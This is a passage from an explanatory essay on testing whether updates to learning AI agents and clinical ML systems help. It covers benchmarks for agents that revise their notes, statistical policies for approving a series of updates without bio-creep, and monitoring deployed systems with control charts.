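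## How can one test whether a revision helped?

Suppose the laboratory's agent got 78% of its thyroid reports right in January and 84% in June, after storing twenty lessons. The lessons may have helped, but June's cases may also have been easier, the supplier may have replaced the underlying model, or the difference may be due to chance. Even if the lessons did raise the average, reports for some group of patients could have become less accurate.

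A higher score also doesn't show what the system learned. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, gave agents tasks with hidden rules. In one, an agent counts flights for an expense audit and has to leave out any in "review queue B8". The task names Lufthansa as an example, and feedback on practice attempts shows that Thai Airways also belongs in the queue but ITA Airways does not. The hidden rule is that B8 contains the founding members of Star Alliance, an airline group, so the agent should also leave out United Airlines, which never came up in practice. An agent can pass the practice tasks just by listing Lufthansa and Thai Airways, so it takes a test with new airlines to show whether it learned the rule.

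Most agents missed it. With GPT-6-Luna as the underlying model, the best methods of updating notes gained at most 5 percentage points over an agent that never updated. Agents using these methods left out only 6% to 12% of the new members, while an agent that kept the raw record of its practice left out 20%. The updated notes usually contained the member revealed in practice but almost never the group's name.

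Two of these methods solved 8% of the test inputs that contained new members, but about 60% with a stronger model, GPT-6-Sol. The same method of keeping notes can therefore fail with one model and work with another, so a developer who changes the model has to repeat the test.

### The parts of a sound test

Lin and colleagues built EvoPathBench, a benchmark published in September 2026, to separate real learning from these other explanations. An agent receives learning tasks in a fixed order and may update its notes after each. The researchers save a frozen copy of the notes before the first task and after every update. They test each copy on held-out cases and never show the agent the results.

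They run two comparisons on the same held-out cases. The first compares the learning agent with a system that has the same model and goes through the same tasks but stores nothing. If June's cases are easier, they are easier for this system too. The second compares the agent with itself when its notes are switched off, which shows whether any improvement depends on the notes.

Frozen copies matter because a system can improve and then get worse. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) saved copies throughout training and found that some useful intermediate versions later collapsed. A test of only the final version would have missed them. Of the three update methods compared, only one improved performance on all three kinds of tasks, which were those used to monitor progress, new tasks of the same kind, and tasks from other subjects.

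### Simulated trading as a test

In EvoPathBench, the agent trades a single asset in a simulated market. Lin and colleagues generated the price movements from patterns in public records of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Each task lasts 24 steps, and the agent can place orders at three of them. Its score is

score = return − 0.01 × (limits broken) − 2 × (excess drawdown)

The return is the agent's gain or loss as a share of its starting wealth. Drawdown is the largest fall in wealth from an earlier peak, and only the part above the permitted limit counts toward the penalty. If the limit is 20% and the agent's wealth falls 25% from its peak, the penalty is 10 percentage points.

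The tasks fall into six families, which feature lasting trends, temporary price deviations, high trading costs, sudden jumps, other traders who react to recent orders, and strict limits on risk. The agent's orders affect later prices in some markets but not in others. The agent does not see which family a task belongs to.

Each stream contains five learning tasks and follows one of three designs. The thyroid examples below are invented.

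| Design | Learning tasks | What it tests | A thyroid equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated evidence | five from one family | use of a lesson on new tasks | five patients with pituitary disease |
| Unrelated learning | two from one family, then three from others | retention of the earlier lesson | two patients with pituitary disease, then three with other problems |
| Reversed rule | three under one rule, then two under its opposite | replacement of an outdated lesson | three results from the old analyser, then two from a new one that needs different cut-offs |

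The benchmark has 100 streams for each combination of design and family, or 1,800 in all.

### Measuring gain, forgetting and revision

Let Y be the score on a held-out task, with a number for how many updates came before it. Y₂, for example, is the score after two updates. The main measures are:

gain = average of (Y of the learning system − Y of the non-learning system)

artifact effect = average of (Y with the notes − Y with the notes switched off)

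retention loss on one path = Y₂ − Y₅ if the score fell, and 0 if it did not

revision gain = average of (Y₅ − Y₃ for the learning system) − (Y₅ − Y₃ for the non-learning system)

A path is one run of the agent through one stream. The agent takes the retention test after the two tasks that teach a lesson and again after the three unrelated tasks. It takes the revision test, which uses a task under the new rule, before it has seen any evidence of the change and again after two updates. Another version of the revision gain covers only the first update.

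Here is how the measures work on invented scores for the thyroid agent, given as the percentage of correct reports:

| Measure | Invented scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 84 for the learning system, 78 for the non-learning one | +6 |
| Artifact effect | 84 with its notes, 79 without them | +5 |
| Revision gain | from 60 to 75 for the learning system, from 70 to 72 for the non-learning one | +13 |

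The revision gain of 13 points overstates the learning system's final lead, which is only 3 points. Most of the gain comes from undoing the harm that the system's outdated lesson did when the rule changed, so the final scores have to appear next to the revision gain.

An average can also hide severe forgetting. Suppose that on ten paths, one agent loses 3 points every time, while another loses 30 points on one path and nothing on the rest. Both have an average retention loss of 3. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average over the worst tenth of losses, which would be 3 for the first agent and 30 for the second.

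Retention loss counts drops in score and ignores gains, so chance alone produces some loss. A system whose score goes up or down by 4 points with equal probability has not changed on average, but its average loss is 2 points. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the non-learning system's loss.

### What happened in the trading tests

Lin and colleagues compared nine methods with the non-learning system, using two underlying models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. The table shows five of them. Four write skill documents, and the fifth, the single-evidence memory, stores a rule as soon as one task suggests it. The figures appear to be percentage points of the trading score. Retention losses are relative to the non-learning system, so a negative number means less forgetting.

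| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on shifted tasks | Retention loss | Worst-tenth loss | Revision gain after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | −0.207 | −1.662 | 0.284 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.822 | 0.293 | −0.476 | −3.143 | 0.225 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | 0.528 | 5.204 | 0.414 |
| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 | −0.219 | −2.112 | 0.619 |
| Single-evidence memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.312 | −2.270 | 0.716 |

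Similar tasks have new prices and settings. Shifted tasks also present the information differently or change the other traders. SkillOpt gained 0.763 on similar tasks but did 0.273 worse than the non-learning system on shifted ones, so a developer who tested only familiar conditions would have approved it. Over all held-out tasks, switching off its skill document made almost no difference (an artifact effect of −0.032). The document's harm on shifted tasks seems to have cancelled its benefit on similar ones. SkillBoost's artifact effect was 1.238, which is much better evidence that its document helped.

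The retention results show why the comparison system is necessary. The non-learning system's score fell on 23.6% of paths because of variation between runs of the same model, since it had learned nothing it could forget. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, on 20.8% of paths, but its losses tended to be much larger. The worst tenth of them averaged 12.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the non-learning system.

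That worst tenth accounts for about 87% of SkillOpt's total loss. Lin and colleagues correctly conclude that forgetting is concentrated in a minority of paths. But the same calculation gives 81% for the non-learning system, so much of the concentration may come from the trading test itself. SkillOpt stands out more for the size of its losses. Every other method lost less on average than the non-learning system, although some of them had learned little to lose.

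No method reliably replaced a reversed rule. The single-evidence memory had the largest revision gain after two updates (0.716), but it started 0.628 below the non-learning system and finished only 0.088 above it. SkillBoost recovered after one update, then lost nearly all its advantage after the second.

None of these revision gains remained statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests at once. Measuring nine methods after one update and again after two gives 18 comparisons. If no method had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The ranking of methods on this measure therefore means little. The methods may still be able to adapt, since the agents had only two chances to learn the new rule and a larger test might detect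 a small effect.

### Would the result be the same next time?

Lin and colleagues tested how much results vary by chance by running one finished SkillBoost document 50 times on the same two tasks. It beat the non-learning system in 43 runs on the similar task but did worse in 48 runs on the shifted task. A developer who ran each task only once could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the similar task, but probably not about the shifted one. Even SkillBoost, which had the best average gain of any method on shifted tasks, can produce a document that makes performance worse.

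The order of the learning tasks had an even larger effect. The researchers gave three methods the same five tasks in three different orders and measured the gain after the last update:

| Method | Original order | Reversed order | Another fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | 5.615 | −3.852 | 0.906 |
| SkillBoost | −0.205 | 5.887 | 0.616 |
| Consolidated memory | 0.479 | 2.355 | 2.355 |

Each method ranked first in one of the three orders. The exact figures are uncertain because each method had only ten chances to update in each order. But changing the order moved the gains of SkillOpt and SkillBoost by more than 6 points each, while in the main results the best and worst methods' gains on similar tasks differed by only about 2 points. If a hospital compared two agents on a single sequence of cases, any difference it found might be due to the order of the cases rather than the agents.

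### Does a stricter acceptance rule choose better updates?

A system has to decide whether to keep a revision before anyone knows how it will perform. Lin and colleagues compared two rules for deciding this about skill documents. Under the safeguarded rule, a candidate revision had to raise the score on internal test cases without worsening the results on too many of them. The open rule had neither requirement. The researchers then tested all the candidates on held-out tasks.

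| | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between internal and held-out tests | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that improved held-out performance | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates that the rule selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Harmful updates | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates, but they also made the system miss improvements it would otherwise have adopted. The zero for the open rule probably means that it never kept the old document when a better one was available. It does not mean that the rule always found the best candidate, since it selected only about half of the beneficial ones.

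The safeguards prevented harm mostly by accepting fewer updates. In the wider experiment, they lowered the share of update points at which the system saved anything by 61 percentage points, a steeper fall than in harmful updates, which dropped by half. The internal tests predicted held-out results no better than before. The share of accepted updates that helped tripled, perhaps because the safeguards filter out edits that change nothing, but seven in ten accepted updates still brought no improvement.

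The safeguards still helped, raising the gain on shifted tasks by 1.420 and reducing retention loss by 0.300. Proposing more candidates was less dependable. When the system proposed four instead of one, the best candidate was better by 0.496, but the gain on shifted tasks fell by 1.463. With more candidates, the system is more likely to find one that does well on the internal tests by luck.

Safeguards can also block a revision that the system needs. In one stream with a reversed rule, SkillBoost tested its candidates on three tasks from before the change and one from after it. The table shows the change in score for three of them:

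| Candidate | Three earlier tasks, on average | New task | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.680 | +3.380 | +0.335 |
| B | −2.936 | +12.141 | +0.833 |
| C | +5.292 | −8.924 | +1.738 |

SkillBoost rejected all three candidates because each made one of the four test tasks worse. Its rule required that fewer than 25% of the tasks get worse, and one task in four is exactly 25%, so the rule allowed no losses. Choosing by the overall average would have been no better for the new conditions, because candidate C has the highest average but does worst on the new task.

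An old case is a fair test only if its recorded answer is still correct. If the thyroid laboratory buys an analyser that needs different cut-offs, a correct new rule may fail on stored results from the old machine. Before testing the rule, the maintainers should correct or retire the cases that the change affects. They should keep the rest, which can still reveal real forgetting.

### Tests in other changing environments

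In *PAST-Bench*, a benchmark for personal assistants, agents were better at replacing outdated information when they had access to what they had saved. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 204 tasks in 26 scenarios, clearing the conversation between tasks and testing the later tasks both with and without this access. In some scenarios, a new fact or procedure replaced an old one, and the agent had to use the new version without letting the old one affect its answer. There, access to saved material raised GLM-5.1's score from 0.53 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other models whose results the paper gives in full also improved.

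The contrast with EvoPathBench could arise because the agent receives an authoritative correction in PAST-Bench, while in the trading streams it has to infer from its results that a rule no longer holds. Qiu and colleagues found a similar difference when their agents improved by about 15 percentage points after the instructions explained that each label stood for a named group, without saying which one, and how to use the feedback. An agent may therefore handle an announced change to a drug guideline well and still fail to notice that a laboratory's results have drifted.

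PAST-Bench also has control tasks, which check whether an agent could have succeeded by a shortcut or by using outdated information. Xue and colleagues also examine logs for signs that the agent saved, retrieved and used the right material. The agent frameworks Hermes and nanobot both gained 0.13 from their saved material. But nanobot's gain came mostly from one type of task, and its logs gave weaker evidence that the saved material was responsible. Xue and colleagues describe the log evidence as a check on consistency, not proof of cause. They suggest that future tests delete or corrupt a saved item and see whether the behaviour changes.

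Comparison with a non-learning run can mislead. In one of their experiments, they added a rule to Hermes that made it look in its memory before answering questions that depended on the past. The score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, but the gain from memory rose from 0.13 to 0.17 because the score without memory fell even further, from 0.53 to 0.38. A maker therefore has to report the score itself alongside the gain.

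*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment in steps and tests whether agents can keep up. In one series, the agent must publish the same web page each time, while the permitted method, the folder and the access rights change. Eight models solved 43.6% of such command-line tasks on average, but completed only 21.5% of the series, most of which had five versions.

Some of the drop is arithmetic rather than evidence that the agents cope badly with change, because one failure makes the whole series count as failed. If every version had an independent 43.6% chance of success, agents would complete fewer than 2% of the series. They completed far more, probably because versions in the same series tend to be similarly difficult. The figure for whole series still matters to a user who needs the agent to work after every change, but it does not measure forgetting.

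EvoArena's software tasks provide more direct evidence. The researchers counted how often an agent's change to a program broke something that had worked before. Across three models, this happened in about 9% of cases, and in about 6% when the agent also kept a history of changes to its memory. Before each new task, the researchers installed the correct solution to the previous one. This keeps one failure from spoiling later tasks, but it also means the results don't show the damage an agent's mistakes would do as they accumulate.

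These benchmarks show that a single average is a poor guide to whether learning helps. Agents improved at some abilities and got worse at others, and small differences between methods could often have been due to chance. For example, when Xue and colleagues modified Hermes to improve it, the overall gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15. But the gain varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs, so they do not claim a stable overall improvement.

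### From trading to medicine and law

Lin and colleagues argue that their design can be used in other fields, because any field can supply repeated evidence, unrelated learning and a changed rule. They accept that their findings still need testing outside trading, so the numerical results are less certain to carry over than the design is.

Trading suits this kind of experiment because every decision soon produces a measurable result. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and treatment can change the outcome used to check it. Lawyers may disagree about the correct answer, and a court may never settle the question. A medical or legal version of EvoPathBench would need independent experts to judge the held-out cases, which would make 1,800 streams very expensive.

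In the trading score, a large profit can also offset a large loss. In medicine, better reports for many patients do not offset one missed emergency, so the worst-tenth loss should count for more than the average loss. A hospital should also review each case in that worst tenth, because patients with the same rare condition could account for most of them.

Old rules may stay valid longer in law than in a market. A court may have to apply the law in force when the parties signed a contract, so an agent that replaces an old statute with a new one can be wrong about earlier contracts. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in software, where an old procedure can remain right for an older release. A legal test should include questions about cases from before and after the change, and give credit only if the agent applies the right version to each.

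Another difference is how much the model already knows. Lin and colleagues chose trading partly because financial market data is rare in the text used to train language models. Medical and legal texts are common there, so an agent may answer correctly without having learned anything in use. Before their experiment, Qiu and colleagues confirmed that the model knew the members of each hidden group but could not guess the group without feedback. A hospital could similarly test the agent on its held-out cases before the first update and exclude those it already gets right when measuring learning. It should still use these cases to test for forgetting.

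The trading streams also stop after five updates, while a deployed agent may make thousands. Even so, the main experiments used about 1.8 billion tokens, at an estimated list price of 36,000 yuan. Few hospitals could run a test this large before every update. A hospital could run it once to choose an update method, then check each later update on a smaller set of held-out cases.

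## How should a long series of updates be approved?

When a hospital checks every update on held-out cases, a test that is sound for one update can fail over a long series. Suppose a maker submits 20 harmful updates, and the hospital tests each one independently with a 5% chance of approving it by mistake. The chance of rejecting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of approving at least one is 64%.

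A series of updates can also do damage even when every approval is correct. Many tests require only that a new version not be worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and each version is truly 1.5 points less accurate than the last. Each version is within the margin, but after ten approvals the system has lost 15 points of accuracy. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may have to match only the last one approved.

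A larger test set reduces mistaken approvals but does not prevent bio-creep. It can even make bio-creep more likely, because each update that is worse by less than the margin is more likely to pass.

### Which version should a candidate have to match?

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied policies that would let a maker release updates without a regulator reviewing each one. Under their rule, a candidate update is acceptable if it is not worse than the reference version by more than a margin on any measure and is better on at least one.

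Suppose the thyroid system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the margin is 5 points. A candidate with 93% sensitivity and 86% specificity is acceptable. One with 97% sensitivity and 84% specificity is not, because its specificity fell by 6 points. A candidate with 89% on both is also unacceptable, because it improved neither measure.

Even if every update must show an improvement, a maker can, intentionally or not, let a system gradually get worse. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 90%. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both, sensitivity and specificity are down to 88.75%. After eight such updates, they are down to 85%.

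The result therefore depends on the choice of reference version. A policy called Baseline compares every candidate with the original version, and one called Reset compares it with the current version. Here is what each would do if its tests made no mistakes, with sensitivity given before specificity:

| Original | Current | Candidate | Baseline | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 90 | 87.5 / 91.25 | 88.75 / 88.75 | rejects | approves |
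| 70 / 70 | 80 / 80 | 72 / 72 | approves | rejects |

The Baseline policy compares each update with the original system. This prevents a slow decline below the original but allows the system to lose almost everything it has gained since. Reset compares each update with the most recently approved version instead, which protects recent gains from a sudden loss but allows bio-creep, a gradual decline as successive updates are approved that are each slightly worse than the last.

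Feng and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. The candidate in the first row would fail against the original, and the one in the second row would fail against the current version. Apart from errors in testing, no approved version could then score more than 5 points below any earlier one on either measure.

### Two ways to count bad approvals

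A bad approval here means approving a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The Bad Approval Count is the expected number of bad approvals within a window, such as the last 15 months. Keeping it below 0.2 means a hospital should expect at most one bad approval in 75 months.

This limit can be too strict if the maker is also producing large improvements. The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios therefore allow more errors when the system is making proven progress. A benchmark is an approved version that has also proved superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. The two ratios are:

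bad approval ratio = expected bad approvals / expected (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = expected false benchmarks / expected (1 + new benchmarks)

A false benchmark is a version that passed the test of superiority by luck. The formulas count benchmarks rather than approvals because approvals are easy to inflate. A maker could switch back and forth between two versions that are each an acceptable replacement for the other, adding an approval each time without improving anything.

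### How the policies stay within these limits

Feng and colleagues combine three statistical methods. Suppose the maker of the thyroid system proposes one candidate a month, and the limit is 0.2 bad approvals in 15 months.

1. The maker locks the candidate, and the policy gives it part of the error budget. If 15 candidates share the budget equally, each may have a 1.3% chance of wrongful approval.
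2. Laboratories test the candidate on new patients every month for up to five months. Testing five times at 1.3% would exceed the allowance, so a group-sequential test divides the 1.3% among the five looks at the data.
3. At each look, the candidate faces the earlier approved versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first one it fails to match. This is gate-keeping.
4. If the candidate passes every comparison, it replaces the incumbent. If the policy approves another version in the meantime, the candidate must match that one too.
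5. Once the test falls outside the 15-month window, its 1.3% returns to the budget. Spending an error budget and earning it back in this way is called alpha-investing.

Gate-keeping allows many comparisons without dividing the candidate's allowance among them. Suppose the candidate is acceptable compared with the first version but not the second or third. The policy can approve it only by wrongly passing it at the second comparison, which has at most a 1.3% chance of happening. The third comparison can only lower the chance of approval.

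The policy that controls the ratios also tests whether each candidate is a new benchmark. Each benchmark adds to the budget for approvals, so the policy can approve improvements faster. For example, with a limit of 0.2 and two recent benchmarks, the candidates in the window can share a budget of 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6.

If the window never ended, the budget would never be restored, and each new candidate would face a stricter test until almost nothing could pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. A short window avoids this but can let errors accumulate from one window to the next. The researchers conclude that no such policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years and that the automatic policy handle updates in between.

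### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues compared six policies, running each simulation 50 times with a 5-point margin. In one setting, the candidates alternately lowered sensitivity and specificity, as in the bio-creep example. In another, they improved for a while, then repeatedly declined and recovered. In a third, every candidate was 4 points better than the current version on both measures.

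The table gives sensitivity only, because specificity was nearly the same. "Bad" is the average number of bad approvals in the worst window of 15 time points.

| Policy | Slow decline: bad | Final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad | Final sensitivity | Steady improvement: new versions approved | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
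| Approve everything | – | – | 15.00 | 71.1% | 18.0 | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% | 16.2 | 77.9% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% | 3.4 | 77.1% |
| Limit on count | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 3.0 | 75.3% |
| Limit on ratios | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 3.0 | 75.7% |

The Reset policy lost about 7 points to bio-creep in the first setting, and the Baseline policy repeatedly lost its gains in the second. The two policies with error limits made no bad approvals in either setting, although a policy with a true failure rate of about 6% could also go 50 runs without a failure.

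These policies adopted good updates more slowly. When every candidate was an improvement, they finished at about 80% sensitivity, as Reset and Baseline did, but their average over the whole run was one to two points below Reset's. That loss is small compared with the 7-point decline they prevented, though it would matter more to a hospital whose original system was poor.

The guarantees assume a constant population and source of data. The policy that limits the count still worked when performance changed over time but the ranking of the versions did not. It failed when the ranking kept changing, because bad candidates temporarily looked good. In that case, sensitivity averaged 69% over the run, compared with 71% for keeping the original version. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before using either policy.

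### When the population changes

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the limit on bad approvals with a limit on average harm. Its method, learning-to-approve, can refer the patient to a human expert or for more tests instead of making a prediction. Each wrong prediction has a loss, and each referral has a fixed loss on the same scale.

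The method runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves every update at once, others wait for more evidence, and one always refers the patient. After each batch of patients with known outcomes, the method changes the weight of each strategy:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss)

Here λ sets how fast the method learns. It averaged 1.6 in the simulations. At that rate, if two strategies start with equal weight and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every round, the better one has about 25 times the weight of the other after ten rounds. Weight therefore moves towards caution and referral when updates keep failing, and towards quick approval when the population is stable and the updates are good.

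The method guarantees that the expected average loss will not exceed the loss assigned to a referral plus a margin. If a referral counts as a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.06, the expected average stays at or below 0.16. The guarantee does not limit how many bad updates the method adopts, and a year of low losses can offset a month of high ones. A system could also meet the limit by referring every patient, which would be safe but useless.

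The method allows the population to change, even in response to the updates, as long as no model's expected loss differs from its recent average by more than a known bound. A hospital would have to set this bound in advance, and a new analyser could push the difference past it overnight. The method also needs a correct answer for every monitored patient and tracks only one measure of performance.

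Feng tested learning-to-approve on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. In the test, a simulated maker retrained a model every quarter to predict deaths. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Learning-to-approve and a simple policy of repeated statistical tests both kept the average loss near 0.08. Approving every update did best, at 0.075. On a decade of Yelp reviews, repeated tests did slightly better than learning-to-approve.

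Learning-to-approve performed no better than simple testing on either set of real data. The hospital had shifted patients' dates at random within a year to protect their privacy, which may have hidden some real changes. Learning-to-approve did protect against conditions that the data did not contain. In a simulation where the population shifted each time simple testing approved an update, simple testing did badly and learning-to-approve did not.

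### Reusing the same test cases

Testing every version on new patients takes time and new diagnoses, so developers are tempted to reuse an old test set. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions on the same 400 cases. Each has a true accuracy of 84%, and their errors are independent. By luck alone, the best of them will typically score between 88% and 89%. If the developer then builds on that version, later versions inherit whatever features happened to suit those 400 cases.

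Hiding the scores helps but does not solve the problem. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) considers a procedure that tells the developer only whether each candidate passed. Even that result affects what the developer tries next, so the possible histories form a tree. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates (one after a pass and one after a fail), four possible third candidates, and so on. A series of ten tests has 1,023 possible candidates, although the developer will submit only ten of them.

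A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among all 1,023. With a total of 5%, each candidate would have to pass at a level of about 0.005%, which would block most real improvements. The researchers recover some of this lost power in three ways:

- They give more of the 5% to the histories that the developer considers most likely.
- When a candidate passes, its share goes to later tests, which is called alpha-recycling.
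- They take into account that successive versions are usually similar. Two near-copies tend to pass or fail together, so testing both adds less risk than testing two unrelated models.

In experiments, these procedures kept wrongful approvals within the limit and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did. But this protection holds only if the developer sees nothing except the verdicts. The procedures also can't make an old test set represent a new population.

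### Agents that approve their own changes

Software agents can propose changes much faster than a medical manufacturer can, and since 2025 researchers have built similar controls for them. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, cite the 2019 approval policies as a main forerunner. Their rule requires each update to be a real improvement over the incumbent, with no margin, which rules out bio-creep. It also limits the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't one. If the total limit is δ, test number k can use the level

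δ / (k × (k + 1))

These levels never add up to more than δ, however long the series. With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) halves the level each time, which also keeps the total within δ but makes the tenth test's level only 0.005%.

Stricter tests miss more improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulated cases, using the tenth test's stricter level instead of 5% cut the chance of accepting a real but modest improvement from 29% to 5%. They also prove that if each test can gather only limited evidence, a system with a fixed lifetime budget will eventually stop accepting updates.

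The benefit of a lifetime budget depends on the alternative. In 2,000 simulated series of changes to a numerical program, a quick screening test accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of the series. The full method accepted no such changes, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test of each update also accepted none, and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the full method. In other simulations, the lifetime budget did prevent errors that the plain test made, but nearly all of these errors involved accepting changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones.

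Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful instead of the chance of any error. Their method, TRUST, reuses a pool of 200 test cases and demands stronger evidence when a case has already served in an earlier test. They compared it with other rules on three benchmarks of question answering and programming, using two language models and 30 rounds of updates. The averages are:

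| What the rule limits | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accept any higher score) | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| Errors in each round | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Share of harmful updates (TRUST) | 24.8 | 2.8% |
| Any error in the series, looser version | 2.8 | 0% |
| Any error in the series, stricter version | 0 | none accepted |

The last two rows use the approach of Wu and colleagues, which was far too strict for so few test cases. TRUST accepted far fewer useless updates than the rule with no limit, but its final gain was only about a point higher. Many of the useless updates must have done little lasting damage, at least over 30 rounds.

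TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more each. Smaller losses do not count as errors, and like Reset, TRUST compares each candidate only with the current version. Ten updates could each lose 5 points without violating the guarantee, so it does not rule out bio-creep.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds an error budget into a larger agent but leaves open whether the guarantees still hold when the agent generates the data used to judge it. For tests on real software faults, Sengupta left out the control on changes to the agent's prompts and tools because it took too long to run.

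None of these experiments on agents involved a clinical model or a live system. Wu and colleagues' longest run of their current method on a trained model covered two updates to an image classifier, one accepted and one rejected. The medical policies have no record of use on a live system either. Feng noted in 2020 that the FDA had not yet approved any continuously evolving device, so there were no monitoring data from such a device on which to test the policies.

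China does not allow medical devices to learn while in use, but makers can retrain them between releases. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a maker can release a version retrained on new data without a new submission if it does not perform significantly differently from the last registered version. Like Baseline, this rule limits bio-creep, because it compares each update with a registered version. But a small test can easily miss a real decline, so finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that any decline is within a margin.

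## How is a faulty update caught and undone?

Tests before approval cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so some faults appear only once an update is in daily use. Monitoring can catch these faults, but many organisations do little of it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% had a plan for surveillance after release. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift.

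### Telling a fault from a bad month

A clinical AI system makes more errors in some months than in others, even when neither the system nor its patients have changed. Feng and colleagues, in their paper on quality improvement for clinical AI, call this common-cause variation. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline or a faulty update. The two can be hard to tell apart. The hospital review describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. Someone who saw only the worst weeks might have withdrawn a model whose overall performance was steady.

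A control chart plots a measure over time between limits that a stable system would rarely cross. Suppose the thyroid system issues 1,000 reports a month, and doctors find an average of 16 wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the monthly count typically varies by about √16 = 4 in either direction. Many charts set their limits three times that far from the average, here at 4 and 28. A stable system would exceed 28 in only about one month in 450. A count below 4 is also worth checking, because doctors may have stopped reporting errors.

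These limits catch sudden jumps but are slow to catch moderate ones. If an update raised the true average from 16 to 24, each month would have only about an 18% chance of exceeding 28, and the alarm would take five or six months on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small excesses:

new total = old total + this month's errors − 20, or 0 if the result is negative

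The 20 is halfway between the normal average and the increase the laboratory wants to catch. Suppose the chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 12, and the laboratory installs an update at the start of June:

| Month | Errors found | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| January | 14 | 0 |
| February | 19 | 0 |
| March | 12 | 0 |
| April | 21 | 1 |
| May | 17 | 0 |
| June | 24 | 4 |
| July | 27 | 11 |
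| August | 22 | **13** |

The alarm comes in August, although no single month exceeded 28. A lower threshold would trigger it sooner but cause more false alarms. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, patients' blood pressure began to behave differently, and a CUSUM chart with a 5% false alarm rate detected the change after five more patients.

The alarm does not prove that the update caused the errors, since the laboratory may also have bought a new analyser in June. One check is to run the old and new versions on the same recent cases. If the old version now makes just as many errors, returning to it will not help. Feng and colleagues also recommend following hospital announcements, because staff often know about a change in policy or equipment before it affects the data.

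### When errors are hard to count

The monthly count works only if someone soon learns which reports were wrong. When a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking how well it predicts five-day survival, which is known sooner. This substitute doesn't need to meet the standard for judging a new drug, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

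If nobody records the right answers, the hospital can still chart the system's inputs. This can show that patients or equipment have changed, but not whether the system's conclusions are now wrong. Dolin and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance, using methods that need few labelled cases. In the thyroid laboratory, a specialist could recheck a random sample of reports each month. But a sample of 100 would contain only one or two errors in a normal month, so the laboratory would need many months to notice a moderate increase in errors.

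Small groups of patients cause the same difficulty. Suppose the system normally makes one error a month among patients with pituitary disease, and an update doubles that to two. With limits set in the usual way, the chart for this group triggers an alarm only at five errors in a month. The chance of that is about 5% each month, so the fault would last 19 months on average before an alarm. A laboratory that knows an update affects such a group should review the group's cases individually instead of waiting for an alarm.

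### Monitoring in a working hospital

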